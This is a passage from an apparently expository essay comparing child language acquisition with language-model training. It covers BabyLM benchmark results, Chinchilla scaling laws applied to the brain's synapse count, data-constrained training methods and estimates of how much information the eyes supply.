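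Both scores belong to GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, and are imperfect evidence about children. GPT-BERT learns partly by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides, whereas a listener hears only what has come so far. The best model that learned only by predicting the next word, a GPT-2 trained on 100 million words, scored 75 per cent. GPT-BERT's developers also replaced two-thirds of the standard corpus with educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by another language model. That model was trained on far more words than a child ever hears, and GPT-BERT may have picked up some of what that model learned by training on its text.

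Most of these models also train on their corpus several times, and LTG-BERT, an earlier entry, did so 1,500 times. The organisers at first allowed this, arguing that people can return to their memories of what they have heard, but in 2025 they set a limit of ten passes.

From 100 million words, roughly a child's amount of language, a model can learn some social stereotypes as well as grammar. Trhlik and colleagues tested one such model by comparing the probabilities it gave to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Its biases appeared early in training and then stayed fairly level while its grammar continued to improve. Terms for men appeared about twice as often as terms for women in its training text, an imbalance from which it could have learned bias.

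### Sentences that children rarely hear

BLiMP tests constructions that appear many times in most texts. Linguists are often more interested in rules that children seem to learn from very little evidence. For example, to turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A child who had learned to move the first one would say, "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is compatible with infinitely many grammars, so they must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

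Some researchers believe that language models have refuted it, since the models learn grammar without any built-in rules for language. Bazin and colleagues reply that models trained on a child's amount of text have not. On PoSH-Bench, which tests rules of this sort, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent overall. It did little better than chance on questions like the one about the dog, and training on 50 million words didn't help. Models trained on about 10 million words of conversations with children barely distinguished the acceptable "Which article did you file without reading?" from the unacceptable "Which article did you file the report without reading?"

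Adult performance seems a fair standard, because children process grammar much as adults do by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. The failures show that these particular networks don't learn the rules from this much text. They don't prove Chomsky right, because a child differs from these networks in many ways besides possibly having an innate grammar.

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) looked inside a model of this kind to see whether it had learned a general rule. In "Who did the teacher like?", "who" is the object of "like", but it comes at the start and leaves an empty place after the verb. The object also moves to the start in the much rarer kind of sentence "The author, the teacher liked." Most linguists think speakers use the same mechanism for both.

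Desai and Nair took a GPT-2 trained on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus and searched its activations for a direction that encodes whether a sentence starts with a displaced object. Copying the component along this direction from "Who did the teacher like" into a similar sentence without "who" should make the model predict the end of the sentence instead of a word such as "him". They could then test whether a direction learned from questions also worked in sentences like the one about the author.

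Their results suggest that the model may develop a partly shared mechanism, though it depends on the particular words in the sentence. The model also needed far more text than children seem to. Children show some sensitivity to these structures at 18 months, by which age they have heard about 2 million to 18 million words, according to Frank's monthly figures. Desai and Nair conclude that people need some learning biases specific to language. This is reasonable, but better general-purpose learning could also explain why children seem to need less language.

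### Changing the order and kind of text

A child hears simple sentences first and complicated ones later, so many BabyLM teams tried giving their models text in a similar order. They ranked it by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or how deeply clauses were nested. Bazin and colleagues report that these curricula didn't consistently improve the models. Ordering the text by its effect on the model's predictions worked better, but it's hard to see how a parent could do the same for a child.

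Training language models on the kind of language that children hear hasn't reliably helped. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words from either CHILDES, an archive of conversations with children, or Wikipedia got the same score on BLiMP, a test of grammar. In another experiment, models did better with a mixture designed to resemble a child's experience than with Wikipedia. As that mixture was enlarged, its share of speech addressed to children fell from 40 to 18 per cent, and performance did not noticeably drop.

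Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently, because young children have only speech to learn from, so it ought to suit the way they learn. The inference seems too strong for tests like BLiMP. Verb agreement, which BLiMP tests, occurs constantly in both encyclopaedias and family conversations, so almost any text could teach it. Researchers are also uncertain how much children depend on speech addressed to them. Children among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, hear very little such speech and still learn to talk.

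### What twenty families' conversations taught a model

These corpora mix language from many sources, so none of them matches what any one child heard. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, instead trained models on transcripts from BabyView, home videos recorded from the viewpoint of children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained a separate model on the conversations of each of 20 English-speaking families, and others on mixtures of families and on all 20 together. They repeated each experiment five times with different random starting points to reduce the influence of chance.

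The transcripts contain much less language than a child hears in total. The largest has about 726,000 tokens, which a child at Frank's upper bound would hear in about three weeks. All 20 together contain 2.8 million. The study therefore shows what a model can learn from as much language as a child hears in a few weeks or months, even though the recordings cover a longer period.

The researchers tested grammar with Zorro, which resembles BLiMP but uses words that children know. They tested meaning by comparing models' and people's judgements of which words are similar, and by checking whether a model could infer properties from categories. For example, if a "wug" is a kind of dog, a wug can probably bark. In a fourth test, models had to judge which of two events was more plausible in a given situation. The table shows results for the larger GPT-2 model. Guessing would give 50 per cent on three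 of the tests and a correlation of zero on word similarity.

| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Word similarity | Inferring properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The models' grammar improved steadily with more text, but their knowledge of the world did not improve at all. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't easily explain this, because the researchers kept only test items whose tokens all appeared in the families' transcripts. The words "cup", "table" and "fall" might appear many times without a model learning what happens to a cup at the edge of a table, because families seldom explain such things to a child who can see the cup.

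To test the effect of more text, Feng and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on 10 million to 200 million words of dialogue that GPT-4 had written to resemble conversations with children. Scores on all four tests now rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. The synthetic conversations were probably richer and more varied than real ones, and GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about everyday objects such as cups and tables before it wrote them.

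Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families had scores that differed by several points. Some of this was chance, since scores often varied not much more between families than between repeated runs on the same family's text. Combining text from different families didn't reliably improve scores when the total amount of text stayed the same. The larger GPT-2 scored 59.6 per cent on grammar with text from two families and 56.6 per cent with text from all 20.

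Feng and colleagues looked for an explanation in 175 features of the transcripts. The features that most often predicted better scores included how strongly one word predicts the next, how varied the sequences of nouns, verbs and other word types are, and how much the child and the adults say. The researchers note that research on children also finds that both the quality and the quantity of what a child hears matter. But with 175 features and only 25 sets of training text, several of which overlap, some features would look important by chance.

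The study also tested whether the words that were harder for the models to predict were harder for children to learn. Parents filled in a vocabulary checklist about every three months, which the researchers used to estimate the age at which half the children should be saying each word. Children tended to learn a word earlier if the models predicted it more easily. But the models' predictions were no better a guide to this age than a simple count of how often each word occurred. The comparison also used averages across children, so it doesn't show that a model trained on one child's conversations can predict which words that child will learn.

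### Forty-five languages

English is an unusual language for studying agreement because its verbs barely change form. For the BabyBabelLM project, Jumelet and colleagues collected text for training child-scale models in 45 languages. They gathered the equivalent of 100 million English words for nine of the languages, 10 million for 15 and 1 million for the other 21. They trained a small model with 17 million parameters on each language.

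Most models trained on the largest corpora scored above 80 per cent on a test of subject-verb agreement, and scores generally rose with more text. Scores also varied widely between languages. With the equivalent of 100 million words, the French model scored 94 per cent, the English one 82 per cent and the Persian one 71 per cent. The Basque model scored 94.5 per cent with a tenth as much text. Languages that mark agreement more often may give a model more examples of it, though the test sentences also differ between languages. On a broader test of Basque grammar, the Basque model scored only 65 per cent. We therefore can't infer from an English score how many words a learner needs for grammar in general.

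The contrast between grammar and knowledge was much more consistent. On most tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models did little better than guessing in every language, even after further training on examples of the task. Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model, did much better on these tests but not consistently better on verb agreement. It has about 35 times as many parameters as the single-language models, so its advantage may not come only from training on more text.

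Jumelet and colleagues also trained models on two languages at once by adding 100 million words of English to each of the larger corpora. Scores for verb agreement in the original language stayed about the same, while scores on several other tests rose, including one of factual knowledge. This makes sense if English text can teach a model facts about the world that it can use in Dutch, but not how Dutch verbs agree. These results are further evidence that 100 million words brings a model closer to the limit of what it can learn about simple grammar than of what it can learn about the world.

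### What the other trillions add

Some abilities seem to need more language than any person hears, at least with current methods. Jumelet and colleagues cite a finding that attention heads that copy earlier text, like those Vaidya and colleagues found in GPT-2, develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 25 to 50 times the usual estimate of what a child hears. These heads help a model learn a new task from a few examples in its context window, which the BabyBabelLM models couldn't do. Children learn new games from a few examples all the time, so they must have another way of doing it.

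Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of language could at best produce incoherent text. He mentioned a partial exception, a set of small models that showed surprising competence after training on simple stories written by a larger model. A model evidently needs less text when the vocabulary is restricted and the range of subjects is narrow. Much of the text in a large corpus is there because the world contains so many subjects.

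The effect of more text is clearest for rare facts. Suppose a fact appears once in every billion words. Someone who takes in 200 million words by adulthood has less than a one in five chance of coming across it, while Llama 3's corpus would contain it about 15,000 times. A fact that appears once in every trillion words would occur about 15 times in that corpus, but only once or twice in a corpus a tenth the size. The larger corpus would teach a model little more about verb agreement, but it could determine whether the model learns the rarer fact.

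People need less text than language models partly because they can choose what to read, as *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* points out. Someone who wants to know when a particular club was founded can look it up, whereas a model in pretraining can't learn the date until it appears in the training data. The model must also have enough capacity to store the fact.

Specialised skills also need more text, for a similar reason. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes an industry that already earns billions of dollars a year and pays experts to produce training material for particular tasks, such as drafting securities filings or turning old documents into polished Word files. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example solutions, marking guides and explanations of their reasoning. A person with a general education could learn in an afternoon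 to tidy up a document. Patel concludes that pretraining on trillions of tokens has not made models quick to learn new skills.

### How much text is left

If performance continues to rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, as it did for the models trained on GPT-4's dialogues, each equal improvement will require more text than the last. Ten times Llama 3's corpus would be 150 trillion tokens, and ten times that would be 1,500 trillion. Frank warned that developers could run out of high-quality text, and suggested learning more from the text they have.

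Suitable text is scarce even for a model trained on only as much language as a child hears. CHILDES has only about 29 million words of English, less than many children hear by the age of three. Jumelet and colleagues also used books, subtitles and websites, but could assemble the equivalent of 100 million words in only nine of their 45 languages.

People produce far more language than they record. If eight billion people each hear 21,000 words a day, they hear about 170 trillion words a day in total, or 11 times Llama 3's corpus. The number of words spoken is smaller, because many people hear the same words, and much of this speech would repeat what is already in print. But it would also include much that people rarely write down, such as how they teach a child to tie a shoelace or settle an argument over dinner.

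One way to record more of what people know is to pay experts to write it down. If they explain each step, they can supply the kind of missing reasoning that helped the model trained by Ruan and colleagues. But developers mostly use such material in post-training, so skills learned from it don't count as learned from ordinary text.

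## Whether the brain is under-trained by the scaling laws of language models

The brain has many more connections than a language model, and people learn from far fewer words. A language model with those proportions would seem to waste most of its parameters, because a huge network trained on little text usually predicts only slightly better than a much smaller one, and sometimes worse. Researchers can estimate this waste with scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that give a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. Some people apply the best-known of these laws to the brain and conclude that it is severely under-trained. Others take the same result as a sign that brains learn differently from language models.

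### Dividing a budget between size and text

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation who doubles the size of the model must halve the amount of text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much text for every tenfold increase in computation. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, both learned from about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

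Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, each roughly tripling when compute increases tenfold. Kaplan's group had reduced the size of parameter updates on the same schedule in every run. That schedule suited long runs, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

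To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks and scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the usual rule of thumb for compute-optimal training.

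They also fitted a formula to the losses of their models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that a larger model or more text could remove. The exponents set how quickly each term shrinks. Both are around 0.35, so doubling the parameters or the tokens reduces the corresponding term by a little over a fifth.

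In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a mistake in the constants. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The original formula fitted these points badly. One reason was that the original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's group confirmed.

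| Source of constants | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original constants implied that a model the size of Chinchilla should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's two other methods gave about 20. The corrected constants also give about 20, which removes the inconsistency. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise found that the advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens is robust. The individual constants are less certain. For example, the standard error of B is about 1,300, more than half its estimated value.

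### Putting the brain into the formula

If each synapse counts as one parameter and each word as one token, a brain with 100 trillion synapses (Hinton's round figure) would need 2 × 10¹⁵ words to satisfy the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 200 million words by adulthood, which is about one ten-millionth of that, or one word for every 500,000 synapses.

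With the corrected constants, the predicted loss is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(10¹⁴)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(2 × 10⁸)^0.3658 ≈ 1.82 + 0.007 + 1.92 ≈ 3.74 nats per token

Hoffmann's rounded constants give the brain a predicted loss of 3.64 nats, and the unrounded ones give 3.47. With either set, more than 99 per cent of the reducible loss comes from the shortage of training words. A brain with a thousandth as many synapses would have a predicted loss only 0.07 nats higher.

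The formula also predicts a lower loss if the same computation is divided differently. Training 32 billion parameters on 630 billion tokens would take as many operations as training 100 trillion parameters on 200 million tokens, and its predicted loss is 2.03. But a brain can't make this exchange, because a person with fewer synapses still wouldn't live long enough to hear 630 billion words. "Under-trained" means only that the brain's proportions would be wrong if size could be traded for text.

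The table compares the brain with three language models, using the corrected constants. The last two columns show how much of the predicted loss comes from each kind of shortage.

| System | Parameters or synapses | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | From limited size | From limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 2.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
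| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.97 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 2.02 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain, words only | 100 trillion | 200 million | 0.000002 | 3.74 | 0.007 | 1.92 |
| Language areas, words only | 1 trillion | 200 million | 0.0002 | 3.77 | 0.03 | 1.92 |
| Whole brain, with the senses | 100 trillion | 100 billion | 0.001 | 2.02 | 0.007 | 0.20 |

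Counting only the traditional language areas makes little difference to the predicted loss. At the low estimate of a trillion synapses, these areas would need 20 trillion tokens. That is close to what Llama 3 was trained on, but 100,000 times as many words as a person gets. At the higher estimate of 8.4 trillion synapses, they would need 840,000 times as many words as a person gets.

Counting sensory experience changes the estimate more. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that everything a person takes in by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. With 100 billion, the brain would be short of data by a factor of 20,000 instead of ten million, and its predicted loss would be about the same as the smallest Llama 3 model's. That loss is only illustrative, because the scaling law's constants come from text and a network may learn from pictures at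 a different rate.

Sensory experience also has no natural unit. A second of sight could be one token or a million, depending on how finely one divides it. To satisfy the rule of 20 over 18 years of 16-hour days, the brain would have to take in about five million tokens a second. Some measures of raw sensory input might come close to that. But the figure of 20 applies to tokens of roughly a word each and would change with a different unit, so reaching it by counting raw sensory input wouldn't show that the brain had the right amount of data.

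### Small models and long ancestries

Llama 3 8B has the opposite proportions to the brain, with few parameters relative to its training data. According to the formula, most of its reducible loss comes from being small, and Meta could have reached a lower loss with the same computation by training a larger model on less text. But as van Duijn and colleagues stress, 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers deliberately over-train small models because they are cheaper to run, which matters when millions of people will use them. The formula predicts that Llama 3 8B's loss is only 0.05 nats higher than Chinchilla's, although the model is about a ninth of the size.

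One could argue that the brain is over-trained too, since evolution began shaping it long before birth. If each human ancestor took in 100 billion tokens of experience before having children, 20,000 generations would supply all the tokens that the rule requires. At 25 years per generation, that is only 500,000 years, and animals have had eyes and brains for more than 500 million. Even at a hundredth of the human rate, they would have taken in about 200 tokens for every synapse in a human brain over that time, ten times the compute-optimal amount.

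The weakness of this argument is that a model keeps what it learns from each batch of text, whereas an animal's synapses die with it and its descendants inherit only its genes. Patel gives the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes, or one bit for about every 4,000 synapses, so evolution can't have set the strength of each synapse individually. He compares evolution's role to choosing a network's design and training objective. A developer makes such choices before training begins, and the formula has no term for how good they are.

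### What infinitely many parameters would save

Patel argues that the brain's size does not explain why people need so few words. Larger models learn more from each token, but by the Chinchilla formula, he says, even a model with infinitely many parameters would need only about ten times less data than a compute-optimal one with the same loss.

His figure follows from the way the two terms balance. If a developer has already found the best division of the budget, moving a little of it from text to parameters shouldn't change the loss. Increasing N by one per cent lowers the size term by about α per cent of its value, and reducing D by one per cent raises the data term by about β per cent of its value. At the best division these effects cancel out:

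α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the reducible loss is (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With infinitely many parameters, the size term disappears. The model can then reach the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′, for which

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Rearranging this gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the corrected constants for Hoffmann's scaling law, the brain's predicted loss is 3.74, counting its 100 trillion synapses as parameters and its language input as 200 million tokens. Even infinitely many synapses would barely lower this loss. A compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with only 54 million parameters, but it would need 1.4 billion tokens, 7.1 times as many as the brain. With Hoffmann's unrounded constants, the ratio is 8.5.

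This is poor performance for a network with 100 trillion synapses. That model would have less than half as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, whose text often becomes incoherent, yet human adults can run a business or write a novel. Patel estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than models, and concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

He adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That is true of A, B and E, which cancel out, but the exponents matter a lot. If both were 0.05, the saving would be a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. No fit to language models has come close to exponents that low, though, and a learner with them would gain very little from each extra word.

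The sevenfold limit also applies only to compute-optimal models, and many current models are over-trained. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on so much text partly to make up for its small size. By the same formula, an infinitely large model could match Llama 3 8B's predicted loss with about 90 billion tokens, 170 times fewer. This difference accounts for a large part of the gap between Llama 3 8B and a person, but 90 billion tokens is still 450 times as many as an adult has heard and read.

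More fundamentally, the formula compares learners with the same loss, and people are poor at predicting text. In the games described earlier, they did worse than a small version of GPT-2. So the law may be right to predict that a brain would have a high loss. People clearly learn to reason and talk from fewer words than models do, but nobody has shown that they reach a frontier model's loss from fewer words. Patel's different curve would have to describe abilities, which the Chinchilla law doesn't cover.

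### Far outside the experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to a particular set of experiments on networks that did not resemble a brain. The largest network had about 16 billion parameters, and the brain has over 6,000 times as many synapses. The smallest training set had 5 billion tokens, 25 times the number of words an adult has encountered. All the networks were transformers, and none completed a full pass through the corpus.

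The ratio of tokens to parameters is a bigger problem than either number alone. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula worked badly for the five runs with the lowest ratios, all below 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these runs had losses up to 70 per cent higher than others with similar computation, and they left all five out of the main fit. The brain's ratio is about 200,000 times lower than 0.4. If ordinary training does worse than the formula predicts at 0.4 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss of 3.74 nats may be too low for a transformer with the brain's ratio.

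The formula also assumes that a shortage of parameters and a shortage of text add to the loss independently. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which the two interact. This law fits several sets of training runs better than the Chinchilla law does, and mostly predicts new runs better. In one comparison, its error when extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla law's. Patel's calculation depends on simply adding the terms, so a different law could give a different limit. But there could still be a limit, since a law with an interaction can also have a lowest possible loss for each amount of text.

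Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best use of a fixed amount of computation, and had more text than they could use. A developer with little text and plenty of computation would train differently, for instance by using the same text many times. Experiments on this kind of training are more relevant to a child, who can't get a thousand times more words but can remember and think about the ones already heard.

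### Getting more from the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, some of which went through their text as many as 1,500 times. Up to four passes were almost as good as having new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens. After that, each repetition was worth less. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of times a model repeats them after the first pass, the repeated text is worth about as much as this amount of new text:

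D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" estimated R*, the constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses value, at about 15. Four passes through a text, or three repetitions, are then worth 3.7 times as much new text, and sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much. Even endless repetition is worth no more than 16 times as much. For someone with 200 million words, the limit would be equivalent to 3.2 billion new words. Using that number in the Chinchilla formula, with the brain's synapse count as the number of parameters, lowers the predicted loss from 3.74 to about 2.5.

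Muennighoff and colleagues also experimented with 100 million different tokens, about as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered. With a single pass, the compute-optimal model would have only about 7 million parameters. The lowest losses came from models with 20 to 60 times as many parameters and a similar increase in passes. These models had less than half the loss but needed around 7,000 times as much computation. So a learner with little text should be much larger than the rule of 20 suggests, although adding still more parameters or passes eventually made the loss rise.

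How many times a model can usefully train on the same text depends on how it learns. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text. Each pass can corrupt the text differently, so the model gets a new problem to solve. The paper finds that diffusion models do better when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies models trained on ample text of one kind but very little of the others. A child is in a somewhat similar position, with few words but an almost continuous supply of sights and sounds, although the paper covers only language models.

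*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested how low the loss could go with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of text, which happens to be Patel's estimate for an adult. With ordinary methods, making too many passes over the text or using too large a model led to overfitting, in which the model fits the details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

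The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a procedure that pulls every parameter towards zero during training, so that a parameter stays large only if the text keeps giving it a reason to. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models were always better, and their loss followed a simple formula:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. An exponent of 1.02 means that doubling the parameters halves the remaining loss from limited size, whereas in the Chinchilla formula it removes only about a fifth. Extra parameters are therefore more useful with careful training than the earlier law suggests. But 3.43 is the lowest loss that any model trained this way could reach on 200 million tokens, according to the fit, and the high exponent only makes the loss approach it faster.

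Kim and colleagues lowered this limit by training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. A group of models with 300 million parameters each would approach 3.34 as the number of models grew, and three were enough to beat the limit for a single model. Training each model for more passes over the text, with less weight decay, lowered the limit further to 3.27. This would usually cause overfitting, but the models overfit in different ways, so averaging removed many of their mistakes. One explanation is that each model tends to rely on the first useful pattern it finds, and this pattern differs between models.

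Using larger models in larger groups gave the best result. The researchers estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match it, even with unlimited computation. They also trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the group's benefit. So some of the gain comes from how the models learn, and a much smaller network can keep it after training.

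These experiments weaken Patel's argument, since better training lowered a limit that the Chinchilla law treats as fixed. However, the gain is small compared with the gap he is trying to explain. Multiplying the savings from infinitely many parameters (7), endless repetition (16) and the methods of Kim and colleagues (5) gives a factor of about 600, while Llama 3 had about 75,000 times as many tokens as an adult. Even 600 is too high, because Muennighoff and colleagues found that extra parameters lose their value faster than repeated text does, and Kim's ordinary training already included some of both. The methods are recent, though, and developers had little reason to look for better ones until text became scarce.

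### A brain built for little data

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen proposes that the brain's extra synapses help it learn from little experience. Ordinary training can get stuck because the network quickly finds something that works, usually a mixture of memorised details and shortcuts, and then stays close to it. To find the real rule, it might have to change almost everything it has learned. Branwen suggests that an enormous number of parameters makes it easier to move from one solution to another, and that large changes at each training step keep the network from settling too early.

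He draws on a phenomenon called grokking. In the original experiments, a small network memorised the answers to arithmetic problems but got nearly every new problem wrong. After much more training, it suddenly began to solve the new problems because it had learned a general method. Strong weight decay makes this more likely because it penalises large parameters, and memorising many separate answers tends to require larger parameters than a general method does.

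The idea would also explain why people forget so much. GPT-3 can sometimes reproduce a page of text that it saw only once in training, but hardly anyone can do so after one reading, and most people remember almost nothing from early childhood. A network that keeps making large changes to itself would lose details in the same way. Branwen points to Solomon Shereshevsky, a man with an extraordinary memory studied by the psychologist Alexander Luria. Shereshevsky struggled with figures of speech and with recognising faces, which looked different to him each time. Branwen concedes that other evidence fits the idea less well, since practice at remembering facts seems to help people generalise.

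One reason to agree with his own rating of the hypothesis as "unlikely" is that he developed it to explain a long list of puzzles about brains and networks, including sleep, childhood amnesia and the slow development of children. Its fit with these puzzles is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The clearest examples of grokking also come from small networks learning simple problems. A language model can't handle most conversations by memorisation alone, and may already have to learn general rules.

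Kim and colleagues' results support only half of Branwen's hypothesis. They found that very large models can learn well from little text if something prevents overfitting, and Branwen cites their work as consistent with his proposal. But their loss fell smoothly as models grew, with no sign of the sudden improvement he expects. If strong weight decay is enough to make a large model generalise, the model may not need to memorise its training data first. Their estimated loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model is also hard to reconcile with the idea that size is the main thing missing, unless his large, repeated changes would lower it much further.

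Branwen answers that nobody has tried. He blames the Chinchilla paper for ending most research on models that are too large for their data, because it gave developers a good reason to stop adding parameters. He proposes training a network with perhaps 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million words, with as much variety and as little repetition as possible. The size of the changes to the network's weights would rise and fall in cycles during training. He predicts that the network would do badly on new material for a long time and then improve at many skills at once, and he expects it to make fewer strange mistakes on hard problems than an ordinary model.

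One pass through that much text would take about 6 × 10²² operations, a tenth of what it took to train Chinchilla. The number of parameters is a bigger obstacle. At two bytes each, they would fill 200 terabytes of memory before training began, and finding the right settings would probably take many attempts. Branwen therefore suggests starting with arithmetic or image recognition, where a small network could show whether this kind of training helps with the hardest problems. The largest single models that Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens had 1.4 billion parameters. The brain has about 70,000 times as many synapses.

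## Why people need fewer words than models do

If the brain's size doesn't fully explain how people learn from so few words, other things must help. People may learn mainly through their senses, and much of the learning may have happened through evolution before they were born. They also bring years of experience to each new task, choose some of what they learn, and can practise in their imagination. These explanations are compatible, but evidence limits how much of the gap between people and models each can explain.

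### What the eyes take in

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that a small child has already taken in more data than a language model. His calculation, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, begins with a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, which a person would need 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has received

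16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By Yann LeCun's figures, a four-year-old has received nearly 60 times as much data through the eyes as the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a large language model. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing the world and acting in it.

His figure for the optic nerves is probably too high. The two nerves have about two million fibres, so 20 megabytes a second means 80 bits a second for each fibre. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, measured the rate in guinea pigs by showing films of natural scenes to the retina and recording from the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each cell sent 6 to 13 bits a second on average, depending on its type. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a similar rate, about 7.5 bits a second, in awake mice.

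If each of a million cells sends roughly 10 bits a second, a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second. The other eye sees mostly the same scene, so it might add only 2 million more. The total of 12 million bits a second is about a thirteenth of LeCun's figure. Even this total may be too high, because Koch and colleagues treated the cells as independent, although their signals partly overlap.

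Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes LeCun using a lower figure for the optic nerve, about one megabyte a second. This gives a four-year-old about 10¹⁴ bytes, no more than he now attributes to a large model's training text. He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, but his argument now depends on the child taking only four years to receive as much data as a person could read in 400,000 years.

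A fairer comparison would also allow for how predictable text is. English carries only about one bit per character, so a four-character token carries about 4 bits, although a computer may use 16 to store it. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, among the largest that developers of open models have reported, therefore contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By age 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds. At the rate based on guinea pigs, the child's eyes have sent 15 times as much information as the corpus contains.

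This ratio depends heavily on where one measures. *The restless brain* estimates that only a million bits a second leave the retina and that 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) instead measures how much information people can use. A fast typist produces two five-character words a second, which is 10 bits a second at one bit per character. Memorising a pack of cards, playing the computer game StarCraft and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded give rates of the same order, though reading may reach 45 bits a second.

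| What is measured | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Multiple of the text corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 figure | 160 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 200 |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's lower figure | 8 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Optic nerves, based on guinea pigs | 12 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 15 |
| Output of the retina, lower estimate | 1 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 |
| Input to the visual cortex | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹² | 0.01 |
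| Information used in behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.00001 |

At the last row's rate of 10 bits a second, someone could take in about 3.8 billion bits during the waking hours of their first 18 years. The 200 million words that Patel estimates for an adult would carry about a billion bits. Language would make up about a quarter of everything a person could have learned, even though it is a tiny fraction of what reaches the eyes.

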